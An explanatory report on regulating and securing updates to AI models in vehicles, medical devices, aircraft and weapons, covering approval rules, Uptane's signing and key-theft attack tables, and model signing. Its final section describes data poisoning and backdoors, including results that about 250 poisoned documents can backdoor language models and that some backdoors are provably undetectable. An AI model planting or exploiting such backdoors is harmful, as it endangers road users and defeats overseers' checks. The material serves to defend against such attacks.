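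Most of the vehicle tests in the standard concern the update process. Testers interrupt an update to see whether the car recovers, check that an update won't start without enough power, and try to unlock the doors from inside while one is running. They don't test whether the car drives better or worse with the new software. Instead, the standard requires the maker to have a process for validating the updated functions.

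The standard also requires the owner to confirm each over-the-air update before it starts. This respects the owner's wishes, but some of the carmaker's 100,000 cars would probably stay on version A for months, and the maker would have to keep monitoring both versions.

In February 2025, two Chinese authorities issued a notice that sets out when an update needs a permit. *MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission*, an analysis by the law firm CMS, describes four routes for updates. The route depends partly on the vehicle's "main technical parameters", which are entries in its official specification, not a network's weights.

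| Kind of update | What the maker must do first |
|---|---|
| Leaves the official specification unchanged | File the update with the authorities |
| Changes the specification | Obtain a product change permit and file the update |
| Concerns autonomous driving functions | Obtain a permit |
| Removes a defect or carries out a recall | Follow the recall rules and stop producing and selling the defective cars |

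Version B could fall into the first group or the last. A filing may be enough if the carmaker describes it as an improvement, but releasing the same file counts as a recall if the authorities regard version A's misses in poor light as a defect. The authorities review the filings because one purpose of the notice is to stop carmakers from hiding defects by repairing them over the air.

The United States has no such approval step at the federal level. Carmakers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA acts afterwards through investigations and recalls. Waymo could therefore send out its fixes without waiting for NHTSA's approval. The agency is collecting comments until July 31, 2027 on new voluntary guidance for automated driving, which may include chapters on safety cases and on enhancements after deployment, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

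### Medical devices and plans approved in advance

Makers of medical devices in the United States face stricter rules than carmakers. If a change could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, the maker generally needs a new clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and retraining can easily have such an effect. A December 2022 law explicitly allowed the FDA to approve some changes in advance. The maker submits a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) with the device, and after approval it can make the planned changes without another submission.

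According to the FDA's guidance, a plan for an AI device has three parts. The description of modifications lists the specific changes the maker intends to make. The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain, test and release each change, and what results the change must achieve. The impact assessment compares the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

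Suppose a company sells a program that flags collapsed lungs on chest X-rays so that radiologists look at those images first. It wants to reduce false alarms by retraining on images from more hospitals. The description would limit the plan to this kind of retraining, with the same network design and the same patient population. In the impact assessment, the company would have to address the risk that a program with fewer false alarms also misses more small collapses. The protocol might therefore require a non-inferiority test on X-rays the developers have never seen, with a margin of two percentage points for missed cases, both overall and among patients over 80.

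The company retrains the program and tests it on 600 X-rays that show a collapsed lung. The new version misses nine cases that the authorised version found, and finds twelve that the authorised version missed. By the formula from the carmaker's non-inferiority test, the drop in detection rate could plausibly be as high as 0.76 percentage points, so the new version passes overall. But on the 150 X-rays from patients over 80, it loses six cases and gains four. The drop for that group could plausibly be as high as 4.8 points, so the update fails and the company can't release it under the plan. It also can't raise the margin or drop the age group, because changes to an authorised plan generally need a new submission.

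A PCCP also can't give a device a new purpose. If the company wanted the program to detect pneumonia or to make the diagnosis itself, the change would need a new review. Under the guidance, planned changes should be specific enough to test, which rules out a plan to "improve performance" by any method that works. A plan can include changes that software applies automatically and changes that differ between hospitals.

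The law also partly protects against accumulated losses. Many devices reach the US market because their makers show that they are substantially equivalent to an older device. If the older device has changed under a PCCP, the new one must be compared with the version the FDA originally cleared or approved. A competitor therefore can't use as its standard a version that has become slightly worse over several planned updates. The rule doesn't set the reference version for the updates themselves, so the protocol has to specify it.

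The FDA's public clearance summaries can show which changes a maker intends, but a maker that follows its plan files no new submission when it makes them. Outsiders therefore can't easily count how many planned updates reached patients, or how many candidate updates failed like the one in the example. Without those numbers, it is hard to know whether the plans only speed up good updates or also let through some that a reviewer would have stopped.

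### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act also allows for changes planned in advance. Under Article 43(4), a high-risk AI system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the provider didn't plan in the first assessment and that affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Under the same article, a change to a system that keeps learning after sale isn't substantial if the provider determined it beforehand and described it in the technical documentation.

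That addition mentions only systems that keep learning. But the general definition already excludes planned changes, so a provider could presumably plan a series of frozen releases in the same way. The documentation must describe the changes and the technical means of keeping the system compliant. The Act gives less detail about what the tests should contain than the FDA's guidance does.

None of this would apply directly to the carmaker. The Act exempts vehicles and aircraft from most of its provisions because they have their own approval laws, but lawmakers must take its high-risk requirements into account when they add to those laws. The Act excludes military systems altogether. Its rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices, don't bind makers yet. Under the Act as passed in 2024, they apply from August 2, 2027, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed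 postponing them to August 2, 2028.

Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are covered only if their design later changes significantly. Makers therefore do not have to reassess every old product at once, but they have a reason to keep their updates small or to describe them as small.

### Aircraft and weapons

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has no established way to approve functions that learn in service. Its 2024 guidance on machine learning covers only models that finish learning before approval. After approval, a new set of parameters is a change to the aircraft's design, which the manufacturer classifies as minor or major. A company that EASA has approved as a design organisation can approve minor changes itself, but major changes normally need EASA's approval.

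EASA's guidance normally classifies a change to the executable code of highly critical software as major, unless the change only varies a parameter value within a range that the applicant has already verified. This exception works for a value such as a fuel tank's capacity, but it is of little use for retrained parameters, because nobody can verify every combination of a network's weights.

US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, covers autonomy in weapons. After a weapon has passed its initial operational tests, any further change requires another round of verification and testing to show that critical safety features haven't degraded. The directive calls for regression tests of the software, automated where feasible, which should identify any new operating states. Looking for new states suits code with a fixed list of modes, such as "searching" and "tracking",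 but new weights can change what the weapon recognises as a target without changing that list.

Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures have changed so much since approval that its intended use is fundamentally different. Routine retraining for the same targets would probably not require a new review, so the people who run and test the programme would decide whether to release it. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need.

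| Rules | Change that needs approval | Approval in advance | Who judges other updates | How to identify the version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 156 | May affect an approved system | No | The maker, under audit | RXSWIN and the maker's register |
| China's update rules | Alters the specification or concerns autonomous driving | No | The maker, which files the update | Identification or version number |
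| FDA | Could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | Yes, with a PCCP | The maker | Version number and device identifier |
| EU AI Act | Substantial modification | Yes, if planned in the first assessment | The provider | Version in the technical documentation |
| EASA | Major design change | No | An approved design organisation | Software part number |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Fundamentally affects an autonomous weapon's intended use | No | Military programme staff and testers | Programme records |

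### Approving the maker instead of the update

On October 22, 2026 the Netherlands proposed that carmakers should run an AI management system alongside the ones they already have for safety, cybersecurity and updates. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, the system would cover data, model development, verification and validation, change control, and monitoring in operation. Authorities would regulate AI through these processes rather than through technical requirements, and would not need special AI tests for each product or a new approval for each model update. They would presumably audit this system, as they do the existing ones.

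The proposal goes further than the FDA's PCCPs. When the FDA approves a PCCP, it knows which changes the maker intends and what results each must achieve. An authority that approved a management system would know how the maker decides on changes and required results, but would not have agreed to any particular change or margin.

The main argument for approval in advance is speed. Suppose version B would prevent one collision with a pedestrian for every 50 million kilometres driven, and the carmaker's fleet covers three million kilometres a day. A 90-day review would delay B for 270 million kilometres, allowing about five collisions that B would have prevented. Waiting is worthwhile only if reviews stop enough bad updates. If a bad update would cause 50 collisions before the maker withdrew it, reviewers would have to catch one in at least about every ten reviews to prevent more collisions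 than the delays allow.

A maker can restrict a function while it waits, as Waymo did with freeway driving, and an authority can let makers release urgent fixes before it reviews them. But switching off automatic braking at night because version A works poorly in the dark would remove the protection A provides.

Another argument for the Dutch approach is that repeating an approval may test very little. If the authority only reruns the same daylight test with the same dummy, almost any competent detector will pass. The maker has far more recordings than the authority and knows far more about the network. Auditors who find that a maker routinely trains on its test images could prevent more bad updates than a track test of each update would.

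The obvious objection to the Dutch proposal is that the maker would judge its own changes while also wanting to release them. The United Kingdom raised this concern in the same UN group in April 2026, when it proposed adding organisational risks to the group's catalogue, including too little independence between development and verification and ineffective management of changes to AI, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Supporters of the Dutch proposal could answer that a management system is the natural place to require such independence, and that carmakers already make most of these judgements under Regulation 156.

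Waymo's school bus fix shows the limits of auditing a maker's process. The company followed roughly the process an auditor would hope to find, yet the fix may have failed. An audit can establish that a maker follows a sensible process, but the maker can still approve a bad version. The authority would catch some bad versions through monitoring, but only after cars had been on the road with the fault.

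Small permitted losses can also accumulate, and after ten releases the authority may know little about the detector actually in the cars. Approvals that expire would help, just as the three-year limit on certificates for update management systems helps with the procedures they cover. A rule that each version must also pass a comparison with the one the authority last examined would help too. The carmaker could then improve the detector for years but could not let it fall below that standard.

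A quick independent test could preserve most of the speed of over-the-air updates. The authority, or a laboratory working for it, could keep a set of images that the maker never sees, run each candidate on them and report only whether it passed. If the whole check took nine days instead of 90, the earlier calculation suggests it would be worth the delay even if only about one update in a hundred were bad, provided the laboratory caught it. The test would still miss faults that appear only in a complete vehicle, such as Tesla's standby fault, and the laboratory would have to replace the images as repeated use made them a less reliable test.

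The images would be the hardest part to arrange. Because detectors depend on the type and position of the camera, the laboratory would need separate recordings for each maker's cars, and perhaps for each model. It could drive those cars itself and pay people to label the recordings. Using images from the maker's own fleet would be cheaper, but then the maker would have seen them, or at least chosen which ones to hand over.

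## Who may load new parameters

When the carmaker or an authority approves version B, the approval applies to one specific file. Each of the 100,000 cars must then check that the file it receives over the network is the approved one and that it should install the file now.

Cars do this mainly with hashes and signatures. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into 32 bytes. Changing a single parameter produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows how to construct two files with the same one. To sign a file, the maker combines its hash with a secret key, and the car checks the result with a matching public key:

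signature = sign(secret key, hash)

verify(public key, hash, signature) = yes or no

Forging a signature without the secret key would take far more computing power than anyone has. The public key can be visible to everyone, but the car must have the right one. If it accepted an attacker's public key, it would also accept the attacker's files.

### Six properties of a secure update

Several attacks are possible even when an update has a valid signature. The table lists six properties that an update should have and, for each, an attack that works if the device secures only the other five.

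| Property | What it means | Attack if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Someone entitled to approve files approved this one | An attacker sends a home-made detector along with its correct hash |
| Integrity | The file is exactly the one that person approved | An attacker attaches the signed description of version B to a different file, and the car never hashes the file |
| Authorisation for this device | The maker wants this car to install the file | An attacker sends a customer's car an experimental detector that the maker signed for its test cars |
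| Freshness | The instruction is the maker's latest | An attacker resends version A with its old, valid signature |
| Compatibility | The file works with the car's code, hardware and other models | An attacker lets half of a genuine update through and blocks the other half |
| Confidentiality | Nobody can read the file on its way to the car | Someone copies the detector and searches for people it misses |

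An attacker who can block traffic to one ECU could break compatibility without a stolen key, by using genuine files to pair a new perception network with an old control part. This kind of mismatch ruined the driving in *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*.

Confidentiality mostly protects the maker's trade secrets, but it also affects safety. An attacker with copies of A and B could run both on the same images and list the people whom A misses but B detects, while most of the fleet still runs A. Encrypting the file in transit makes this harder but not impossible, because the attacker can buy a car and try to extract the file from it.

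### One installation under Uptane

Uptane is the best-known system for securing vehicle updates. Kuppusamy, Brown and colleagues introduced it in *Uptane* (2016), adapting it from The Update Framework, which protects software repositories. The Update Framework is designed to limit the damage when attackers break into a server or steal a key.

Uptane divides authority between two repositories. The image repository holds the files and signed descriptions of them, called metadata. People control it with offline keys, which the repository's computers cannot reach. One option in Uptane's deployment guide is to keep these keys on a USB stick in a safe deposit box. The director repository is an automated service that selects which files each car should install. It signs new instructions whenever a car requests them, so its everyday keys have to be online. If each of the 100,000 cars makes one request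 a day, the director signs more than one set per second on average.

Each repository has four roles with separate keys:

| Role | What it signs | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The public keys of all four roles and the number of signatures each role needs | Replacing stolen keys |
| Targets | The name, size and hash of each file | Detecting forged or altered files |
| Snapshot | The version numbers of all current targets metadata | Preventing mixtures of different releases |
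| Timestamp | The version number and hash of the latest snapshot | Revealing whether anything new exists |

Uptane recommends requiring more signatures for roles whose keys could do more damage if stolen. Root metadata might need signatures from five of eight administrators, and the image repository's targets metadata from three of four. Metadata for the director's online roles should instead expire quickly, for example after a day. Requiring more signatures would not help these roles, because an intruder on the server could use every key there.

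An installation of version B could then go as follows:

1. The maker puts B's parameter file in the image repository. Three of the four key holders sign metadata that gives its name, size, hash, the type of ECU it suits and a release counter.
2. The car's primary ECU, which manages updates for the whole vehicle, sends the director a report in which every ECU has signed a statement of what it is running.
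3. The director checks these signatures against its database. If the car belongs to the first stage of the release, the director signs an instruction that names the file and the serial number of the ECU that should install it.
4. The primary ECU obtains the current time from a secure source. It checks the director's root, timestamp, snapshot and targets metadata, in that order.
5. It checks the image repository's metadata in the same way and compares the two entries for B. The size, hash, ECU type and release counter must match.
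6. It downloads the file, checks its size and hash, and passes it to the ECU that runs the detector, which repeats the checks.
7. That ECU installs B at a safe moment, such as when the car is parked, and signs a new report.

Checking both repositories is called full verification. The Uptane standard requires it for the primary ECU and recommends it for the others. An ECU with little memory or computing power may use partial verification, which checks only the director's targets metadata. An ECU that can run a pedestrian detector ten times a second doesn't need this exception, but a simpler one that controls the brakes might.

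### What an attacker gains from each key

In the next table, the attacker can already intercept and alter messages inside and outside the car. Each row adds more keys to those in the row above.

| Stolen keys | ECU with full verification | ECU with partial verification |
|---|---|---|
| None | Block or delay updates | Block or delay updates |
| Director's online keys | Also install genuine files that don't work together | Install any file |
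| Image repository's timestamp and snapshot keys | Also mix suppliers' releases, and hide updates until the metadata expires | Install any file |
| One supplier's keys | Install any file on ECUs whose software that supplier signs | Install any file |
| Image repository's targets keys | Install any file | Install any file |
| Root keys | The same, and renew expired metadata indefinitely | Install any file |

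An attacker who steals only the image repository's keys can do little with them, because a fully verifying ECU installs only what the director also lists. But if the maker's systems automatically copy new entries from the image repository to the director, they could pass on a forged file. Uptane treats the theft of the image repository's keys as more serious than a break-in at the director.

If an attacker breaks into the director repository, the carmaker uses the offline root keys to replace the online keys. ECUs that perform full verification can receive the new keys over the air. ECUs that perform only partial verification don't check root metadata, so they can't receive the new keys securely. Uptane recommends considering a workshop visit for every car, which also lets mechanics look for signs of an attack. For 100,000 cars, these visits could cost far more than installing more capable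 ECUs would have.

### Security analyses of Uptane

*A Formal Framework for Security Testing of Automotive Over-The-Air Update Systems* (2022) describes attack tests of this design that were generated from a mathematical model and run on a working implementation. In *A Comprehensive, Automated Security Analysis of the Uptane Automotive Over-the-Air Update Framework* (2024), Lorch, Larraz and colleagues checked eight security properties in each of nine scenarios, ranging from no attacker to one with the root keys, and reached a verdict in 69 of the 72 cases. They concentrated on ECUs with partial verification and found eleven weaknesses, six of them new.

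An attacker can keep a car from receiving updates without stealing any key. Metadata expires so that an attacker can't keep resending old instructions, but an ECU can detect the expiry only if its clock is right. The attacker blocks the messages that set the clock and resends the old metadata. The standard did not clearly require the ECU to stop in this case, so the ECU could keep its old clock setting and accept expired metadata. The car would then stay on version A while appearing to be up to date.

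Lorch and colleagues also showed that an attacker with the director's keys and access to the car's internal network can install any software on an ECU that uses partial verification. Kuppusamy and colleagues had expected that the attacker would also need to take over the primary ECU. In two other attacks, the attacker sends old vehicle reports to the director again, which could make it choose the wrong update. Uptane fixed the flaws behind these two attacks in version 2.1, the latest it lists, but was still working on the clock problem when Lorch and colleagues published their results.

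*An Empirical Study on the Security of the Uptane Standard* (Visalom, Antoci and colleagues, 2025) is a review on paper despite its title, and the attack test of an open-source implementation was still in preparation. The review found one passage unclear about which release counters an ECU should compare, although another part of the documentation settles it. It also stressed that Uptane secures only the delivery of a file and does not check it for malicious content.

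The published evidence is therefore more about Uptane's design than about the systems in cars. Lorch and colleagues knew of no complete, freely available implementation, and the partial one in Automotive Grade Linux, an operating system that several large carmakers use, left out some of the metadata checks. *zk-ScalHard* (2026), which calls Uptane the current industry standard, criticises it because the vehicle's report grows with the number of ECUs, which uses bandwidth and slows down checking in the cloud.

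### Keeping the right file in the car

Even if every delivery is secure, an attacker who can write to the car's storage could replace the detector afterwards. Secure boot protects against this. During production, the maker stores the hash of a public key in the chip, where nobody can change it later. When the power comes on, code in the chip's read-only memory uses that key to check the first program, which checks the next one, and so on until the driving software is running. This root key doesn't have to be secret, but each ECU also has its own secret key for signing reports. The secret key is safest in a protected part of the chip that can use it without revealing it.

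If secure boot covers only programs, it does not check a parameter file stored in a separate partition. The detector's code must therefore check the file at every load. It should hash the copy in working memory that the network will use, because an attacker might change the stored file between the check and a second reading.

The car also needs space to store a new file before checking it. If an ECU has room for only one version, an attacker can send it junk that overwrites the working file. The ECU will detect the junk but have nothing left to run. Kuppusamy and colleagues recommend enough storage for both the current version and the new one. For a detector like SMIRK's, the two versions would take 60 megabytes.

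With two slots, the ECU downloads B into the unused slot while A keeps working. It checks the signatures, size, hash and compatibility, and can then run B on a few stored images to see whether the outputs match those from the maker's laboratory. It switches to B only after these checks. If B fails to start, the ECU returns to A without a network connection.

When an update changes several ECUs, they must all switch to the new versions together, and Uptane leaves it to the maker to coordinate this. A central ECU could, for example, wait for a "ready" signal from each of the others before ordering the switch. This would prevent the half-finished update in the earlier example, as long as the central ECU has not failed or come under an attacker's control.

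### Allowing the maker's own rollback

Uptane blocks old versions in two ways. An ECU rejects metadata with a lower version number than the metadata it last accepted, so an attacker can't resend old instructions. The ECU also rejects a file whose release counter is lower than the installed file's. Offline keys protect that counter, so an attacker with only the director's keys can't lower it.

The same rules would block a carmaker that has good reasons to go back to A. The carmaker could avoid this by never raising the release counter, but then anyone with the director's keys could install any old version. Uptane advises against this and recommends raising the counter when cars must no longer accept earlier versions, and giving an old file a new counter value if the carmaker needs it again.

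| Stage | Version and counter | What the car will accept next |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | A, 4 | A or B |
| Staged release | B, 4 | A or B |
| Release complete | B, 5 | B, but not A |
| Maker returns to A | A reissued, 6 | A as reissued, but not B |

During the staged release, A and B have the same counter, so the director can return cars to A immediately. Someone who stole the director's keys could also move cars between A and B, but not to anything older. Once the maker is confident in B, it raises B's counter to prevent this. If the maker needs A after that, the holders of the offline keys have to sign A's metadata again, which takes longer.

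The reissued file has the same parameters and hash as before, so the maker can still identify it as the tested file. This works because the counter is in the metadata; changing a counter inside the parameter file would change the hash. The metadata's own version number must rise every time, even when the release counter stays the same. Lorch and colleagues found that if a maker neglects both numbers, an attacker without any keys can restore an old file.

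Some chips keep a counter in one-way fuses, so even someone who has taken over the ECU's software can't lower it. The counter eventually runs out, and with 32 fuses and monthly releases, it would last less than three years if the maker raised it with every release. The ECU should also wait until B has started successfully before raising the counter, because otherwise it couldn't fall back on A.

### What is different about parameters

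Uptane treats code and data alike, and an update file can consist entirely of data. Parameters still cause problems of their own, starting with size. At 100 megabytes a second, an ECU can hash SMIRK's 30 megabytes in 0.3 seconds, but a three-gigabyte model would take 30 seconds, a long wait before driving. The maker can instead divide the file into blocks and sign a list of their hashes. The ECU can then check each block while loading it and resume an interrupted download.

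Encrypting a large file separately for every ECU takes a lot of computation. To send SMIRK's detector to 100,000 cars this way, the director would have to encrypt three terabytes. The Uptane standard allows a faster method, in which the maker encrypts the file once and then encrypts only the file's short key separately for each ECU.

To save data, makers often send only the differences between the old and new files. This saves little after ordinary retraining, which can change nearly every parameter, but it saves more if the maker trains only small added modules, as in *ContinualDrive*. At four bytes per parameter, those modules would take up about 150 kilobytes, compared with 24 megabytes for the original network. A module is useless, and perhaps dangerous, with any base network other than the one it was trained on, so the signed metadata should include the hashes of the required base network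 and of the complete updated network.

The detector's code and its parameters may come from different suppliers. Under Uptane, the carmaker can delegate signing for particular file names and ECU types, so that the model supplier's key works for detector parameters but not for brake software. The carmaker can also require a second signature from its own safety team. Neither supplier can judge whether all versions of the two products work together, so the carmaker should sign a list of the combinations it has tested.

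Some model files can run programs when someone opens them. PyTorch, a popular tool for training networks, normally saves models in a format based on Python's pickle. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding objects in memory, and those instructions can call almost any function on the computer. Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, PyTorch by default blocks most functions when it loads a model, but older programs may not block them. Safetensors, a format from the AI company Hugging Face, avoids the problem by storing only numbers and a description of the data.

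The danger of a pickle file running hidden code is greatest on the carmaker's own computers, because cars rarely run Python. If an engineer opens a supplier's pickle file on the server that prepares models for the ECU, hidden code could alter every later model before anyone signs it. The carmaker should check the supplier's signature before opening the file, insist on a format that can't contain executable code, and convert models on a computer that can't reach the signing keys.

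A file of plain numbers can still crash code that doesn't check it properly, as CrowdStrike's did in 2024. A file might be labeled as containing eight million parameters but hold only 7.5 million, and the code might read past the end. The ECU should check the signature before it interprets anything in the file, and then check every length, because the maker may have signed a faulty file.

### OpenSSF Model Signing

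The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has developed a way to sign files specifically for models. In April 2025, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues announced the first stable version of its software in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*. The software works with models of any format and size. They recommend checking signatures when someone uploads a model, selects it for an application or uses it to build another model.

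The signature format, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), uses a manifest that lists all the model's files and their hashes. According to OpenSSF, one signature covers the whole manifest, and a separate file holds both, so signing doesn't change the model. For the pedestrian detector, the manifest could cover the parameters, the confidence threshold and the settings for preparing images. If someone then replaced only the threshold, the check would fail, even though the parameters were genuine.

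Makers can sign models with ordinary keys or use Sigstore, a service that doesn't require them to store a long-term key. *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that with Sigstore, the training system proves its identity and receives a certificate valid just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore then records the signature in a public log. If someone at the company checks the log for unexpected entries, a dishonest employee can't secretly release a model in the company's name. A company that doesn't want to reveal when it trains models can run a private log.

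NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has used OMS since March 2025 to sign all the models it publishes in its online catalogue. Its example is a model for dashboard cameras. A developer downloads the model, its signature and NVIDIA's certificate, then runs a command to check whether they match.

OMS establishes a model's origin and integrity. This suits a developer who has chosen a model, but a car also has to determine whether to install it. OMS doesn't require the manifest to specify a device, a release counter or an expiry date, and it has no equivalent of Uptane's director. A car that relied on OMS alone would therefore accept version A again after installing version B, because A's signature remains valid. The carmaker also wouldn't receive a signed report of what each car is running.

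Some of this information could go into the format's optional annotations. In June 2025, OpenSSF (2025) suggested that the model version, training data and hardware could be added. OpenSSF's *What's in the SOSS* (2026) describes plans for a second version of OMS that would bring together several security claims about a model. But a counter in the manifest protects a car only if the car stores the last value it accepted and rejects any lower value. The carmaker could use OMS between the training system and its image repository, and Uptane from there to the cars.

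### Who may train, approve, sign and release

Cryptography can establish which keys signed a file. The value of that check depends on who can use the keys, so the maker should divide the work of releasing an update among different people.

A separate team should test version B and approve its exact hash. The people who train B want it to succeed, and if they also ran the final tests, they could tune it to the hidden images, perhaps without meaning to. The testers should not hold the signing keys, because otherwise one dishonest tester or infected laptop could approve and sign an untested file. The signers need to confirm that the file's hash matches the one the testers approved. The release team uses the director to choose which cars receive B and when, but can't add files to the image repository.

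Requiring several signers reduces the risk further. Suppose each of four keys has a 1% chance of theft in a given year. If any one key were enough, the chance that an attacker could sign a file would be about 4%. If three are required, it falls to about one in 250,000, assuming the thefts are independent. They won't be if all four people use the same signing program and an attacker finds a flaw in it. A three-of-four rule also prevents the maker from signing an urgent fix while two of the signers are unavailable.

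Signing the intermediate steps makes these rules harder to get around. Uptane's guide points to in-toto, a framework in which the maker specifies who may perform each step in producing a file. Whoever performs a step signs a record with the hashes of the files that went in and came out, and a program checks the records against the rules. For B, the file that came out of training must be the one that went into compression, and the compressed file must be the one that the testers approved. If someone swapped a file between steps, the hashes would no longer match. Auditors who examine the maker's update procedures under UN Regulation 156 could use the same records, but the records can't show whether the tests were good enough or whether the approved parameters are harmful.

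For additional assurance in the handover from suppliers, Uptane suggests a video call in which a known contact at the supplier reads out the hashes. It also recommends that the director's automated processes be able to add records to the vehicle database but not change or delete them, so that an intruder can't erase the history of what each car received.

Stopping a release should require fewer people than starting one, because a mistaken stop at worst delays an improvement. The director can stop offering B without the offline keys, so a single engineer on duty could halt the release at night.

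The carmaker may also share control with whoever operates the cars. Under Uptane, a rental company or an army can run its own director and decide which of the maker's signed files its vehicles install. Or the vehicles can require both directors to agree, so that an attacker who breaks into one can't choose the files alone. But then a fix for a dangerous fault has to wait until both organisations have approved it.

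## Authorised parameters that are harmful

A car that checks every signature can still install a dangerous detector, because the people authorised to approve files can approve a harmful file, by mistake or on purpose.

Parameters can be harmful even when their signature is valid. Manipulated recordings can cause the detector to learn something wrong during training, a supplier or an insider can hide harmful behaviour in the file, or someone can change the parameters in the car's memory after the car has checked them. The hidden behaviour is usually a backdoor, which takes effect only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a certain sticker.

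### Poisoned training data

Carmakers train models on data their fleets record. *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes updating a driving model using recordings of moments when human drivers took over. Manipulating such recordings, or the scenes in them, to corrupt a model is called data poisoning.

Human labelling offers some protection, because a reviewer will notice a pedestrian labelled as a car. But Parsons and Li (2026), in *Mirage*, showed that an attack can work with correct labels. They attached a small shape to some of the cars in the training data of PointPillars, a detector that uses laser scans, and the detector learned to associate the shape with cars. With a poisoning rate of 0.5%, it mistook 73% of the pedestrians and cyclists carrying the shape for cars, while its ordinary performance stayed close to that of a clean detector. They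 added the shape to existing scans by computer, so they haven't yet shown that a physical object would work.

Camera detectors may be harder to poison this way. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) found in *BadDet+* that earlier attacks often made a detector report the wrong object in addition to the right one. In one test, the detector still reported the right object in 76% of cases. More poisoned data did not make the attacks reliable. When Dunnett and colleagues controlled the training process, the detector missed objects with the trigger about 97% of the time. A dishonest supplier is therefore probably a greater danger to a camera detector than a stranger at the roadside.

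The success of a poisoning attack may depend on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, although the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. With 100 documents, the attack failed. *SilentCall* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a language model with four billion parameters, which never learned a backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples but often did from about 1,000 or more.

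Neither study tested detectors. If detectors behave the same way, a carmaker can't weaken the poisoning attack by collecting more recordings. In a training set of ten million images, 1,000 images are only 0.01%, while 0.5% would be 50,000.

### Why regression tests miss backdoors

Suppose the toy detector has a third input, x₃, which measures how closely something in the image resembles a certain sticker. The new file gives it a large negative weight:

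s = 2x₁ + x₂ − 5x₃ − 1.5

Nobody in the test images wears the sticker, so x₃ is always zero, every score is the same as before, and the negative flip rate is zero. But a person standing almost still (x₁ = 0.9, x₂ = 0.1) scores 0.4 without the sticker and −4.6 with it. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that a poisoned linear model can be equivalent to a clean one on ordinary data if those data never vary in the direction of the trigger. The two models' predictions were identical on 100 random test samples.

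A larger test set hardly helps, because the rule of three bounds the failure rate only for scenes that occur by chance, and an attacker chooses where the trigger appears. Even if a trigger sticker appears in none of 100 million ordinary images, somebody could wear it on a jacket.

Planting a backdoor often reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) describe backdoors planted by changing the parameters of trained image classifiers. The table shows some of their results.

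| Network and task | Source | Accuracy without backdoor | Accuracy with backdoor | Trigger works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, traffic signs | Choudhary and colleagues | 98.0% | 97.6% | 70.8% |
| ResNet-18, traffic signs | Choudhary and colleagues | 94.4% | 87.4% | 60.8% |
| ResNet-18, blood cells | Eggen and colleagues | 98% | 98% | 96% |
| ResNet-18, tissue samples | Eggen and colleagues | 93% | 87% | 88% |

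A non-inferiority test with a margin of 0.5 points would very probably stop the second and fourth of these networks. The first could pass if the test set were large enough, and a supplier could hide a loss of 0.4 points behind a real improvement. An attacker who knows the tests can also keep trying until a backdoored version passes them, so regression tests mainly catch careless attackers.

Programs designed to find backdoors do little better against these attacks. Choudhary and colleagues tested three on their networks, and the average score was 0.12 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection.

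### The undetectability theorem

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that no efficient test can find certain backdoors. In their definition, a dishonest trainer delivers a classifier h′ and keeps a secret key. With the key, the trainer can change any input slightly so that the verdict flips. Let h be an honestly trained classifier, and let D be a test that outputs 1 when it considers a classifier suspicious. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every test D that runs in polynomial time,

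|Pr[D(h′) = 1] − Pr[D(h) = 1]| is negligible

One version of the theorem applies to any classifier and covers testers who can run it but not look inside it. The trainer builds a check for a digital signature into the network, and an input that carries a valid signature triggers the backdoor. Finding such an input without the signing key would require forging a signature, so a tester can't find even one input on which the backdoored and original classifiers differ. This version assumes only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. An engineer who examined the network might still find the signature check.

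The other version holds even if testers can read every parameter and all the training data, but it covers far fewer networks. Its main example is a network with one hidden layer, where each neuron computes cos(2π(g·x + b)). The numbers in g are random and stay fixed, and only the output layer learns. The dishonest trainer draws each g so that, for a secret vector k, g·k is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an input then shifts every cosine by about half a turn, and

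cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt)

Every neuron's output changes sign, which reverses the model's decision. Distinguishing these numbers from numbers drawn at random without tampering would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers. A similar result holds for one-layer ReLU networks, under a different assumption.

The theorem also means that no formal verifier can quickly prove that no small change to the input can fool an honestly trained network of this kind. Such a verifier could not prove the same for a backdoored network, because a small change can fool it. The verifier would therefore distinguish honestly trained networks from backdoored ones, which the theorem rules out.

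None of this shows that a pedestrian detector like SMIRK's can contain a backdoor that nobody could find by reading its parameters. The detector's layers are not random and fixed, and Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues left open whether the backdoor in their random networks would survive further training. They also expect that backdoors planted through poisoned data usually leave traces. The attacker also has to add exact amounts to the neural network's input values, which is much harder with an object at the roadside than with access to the car's internal network.

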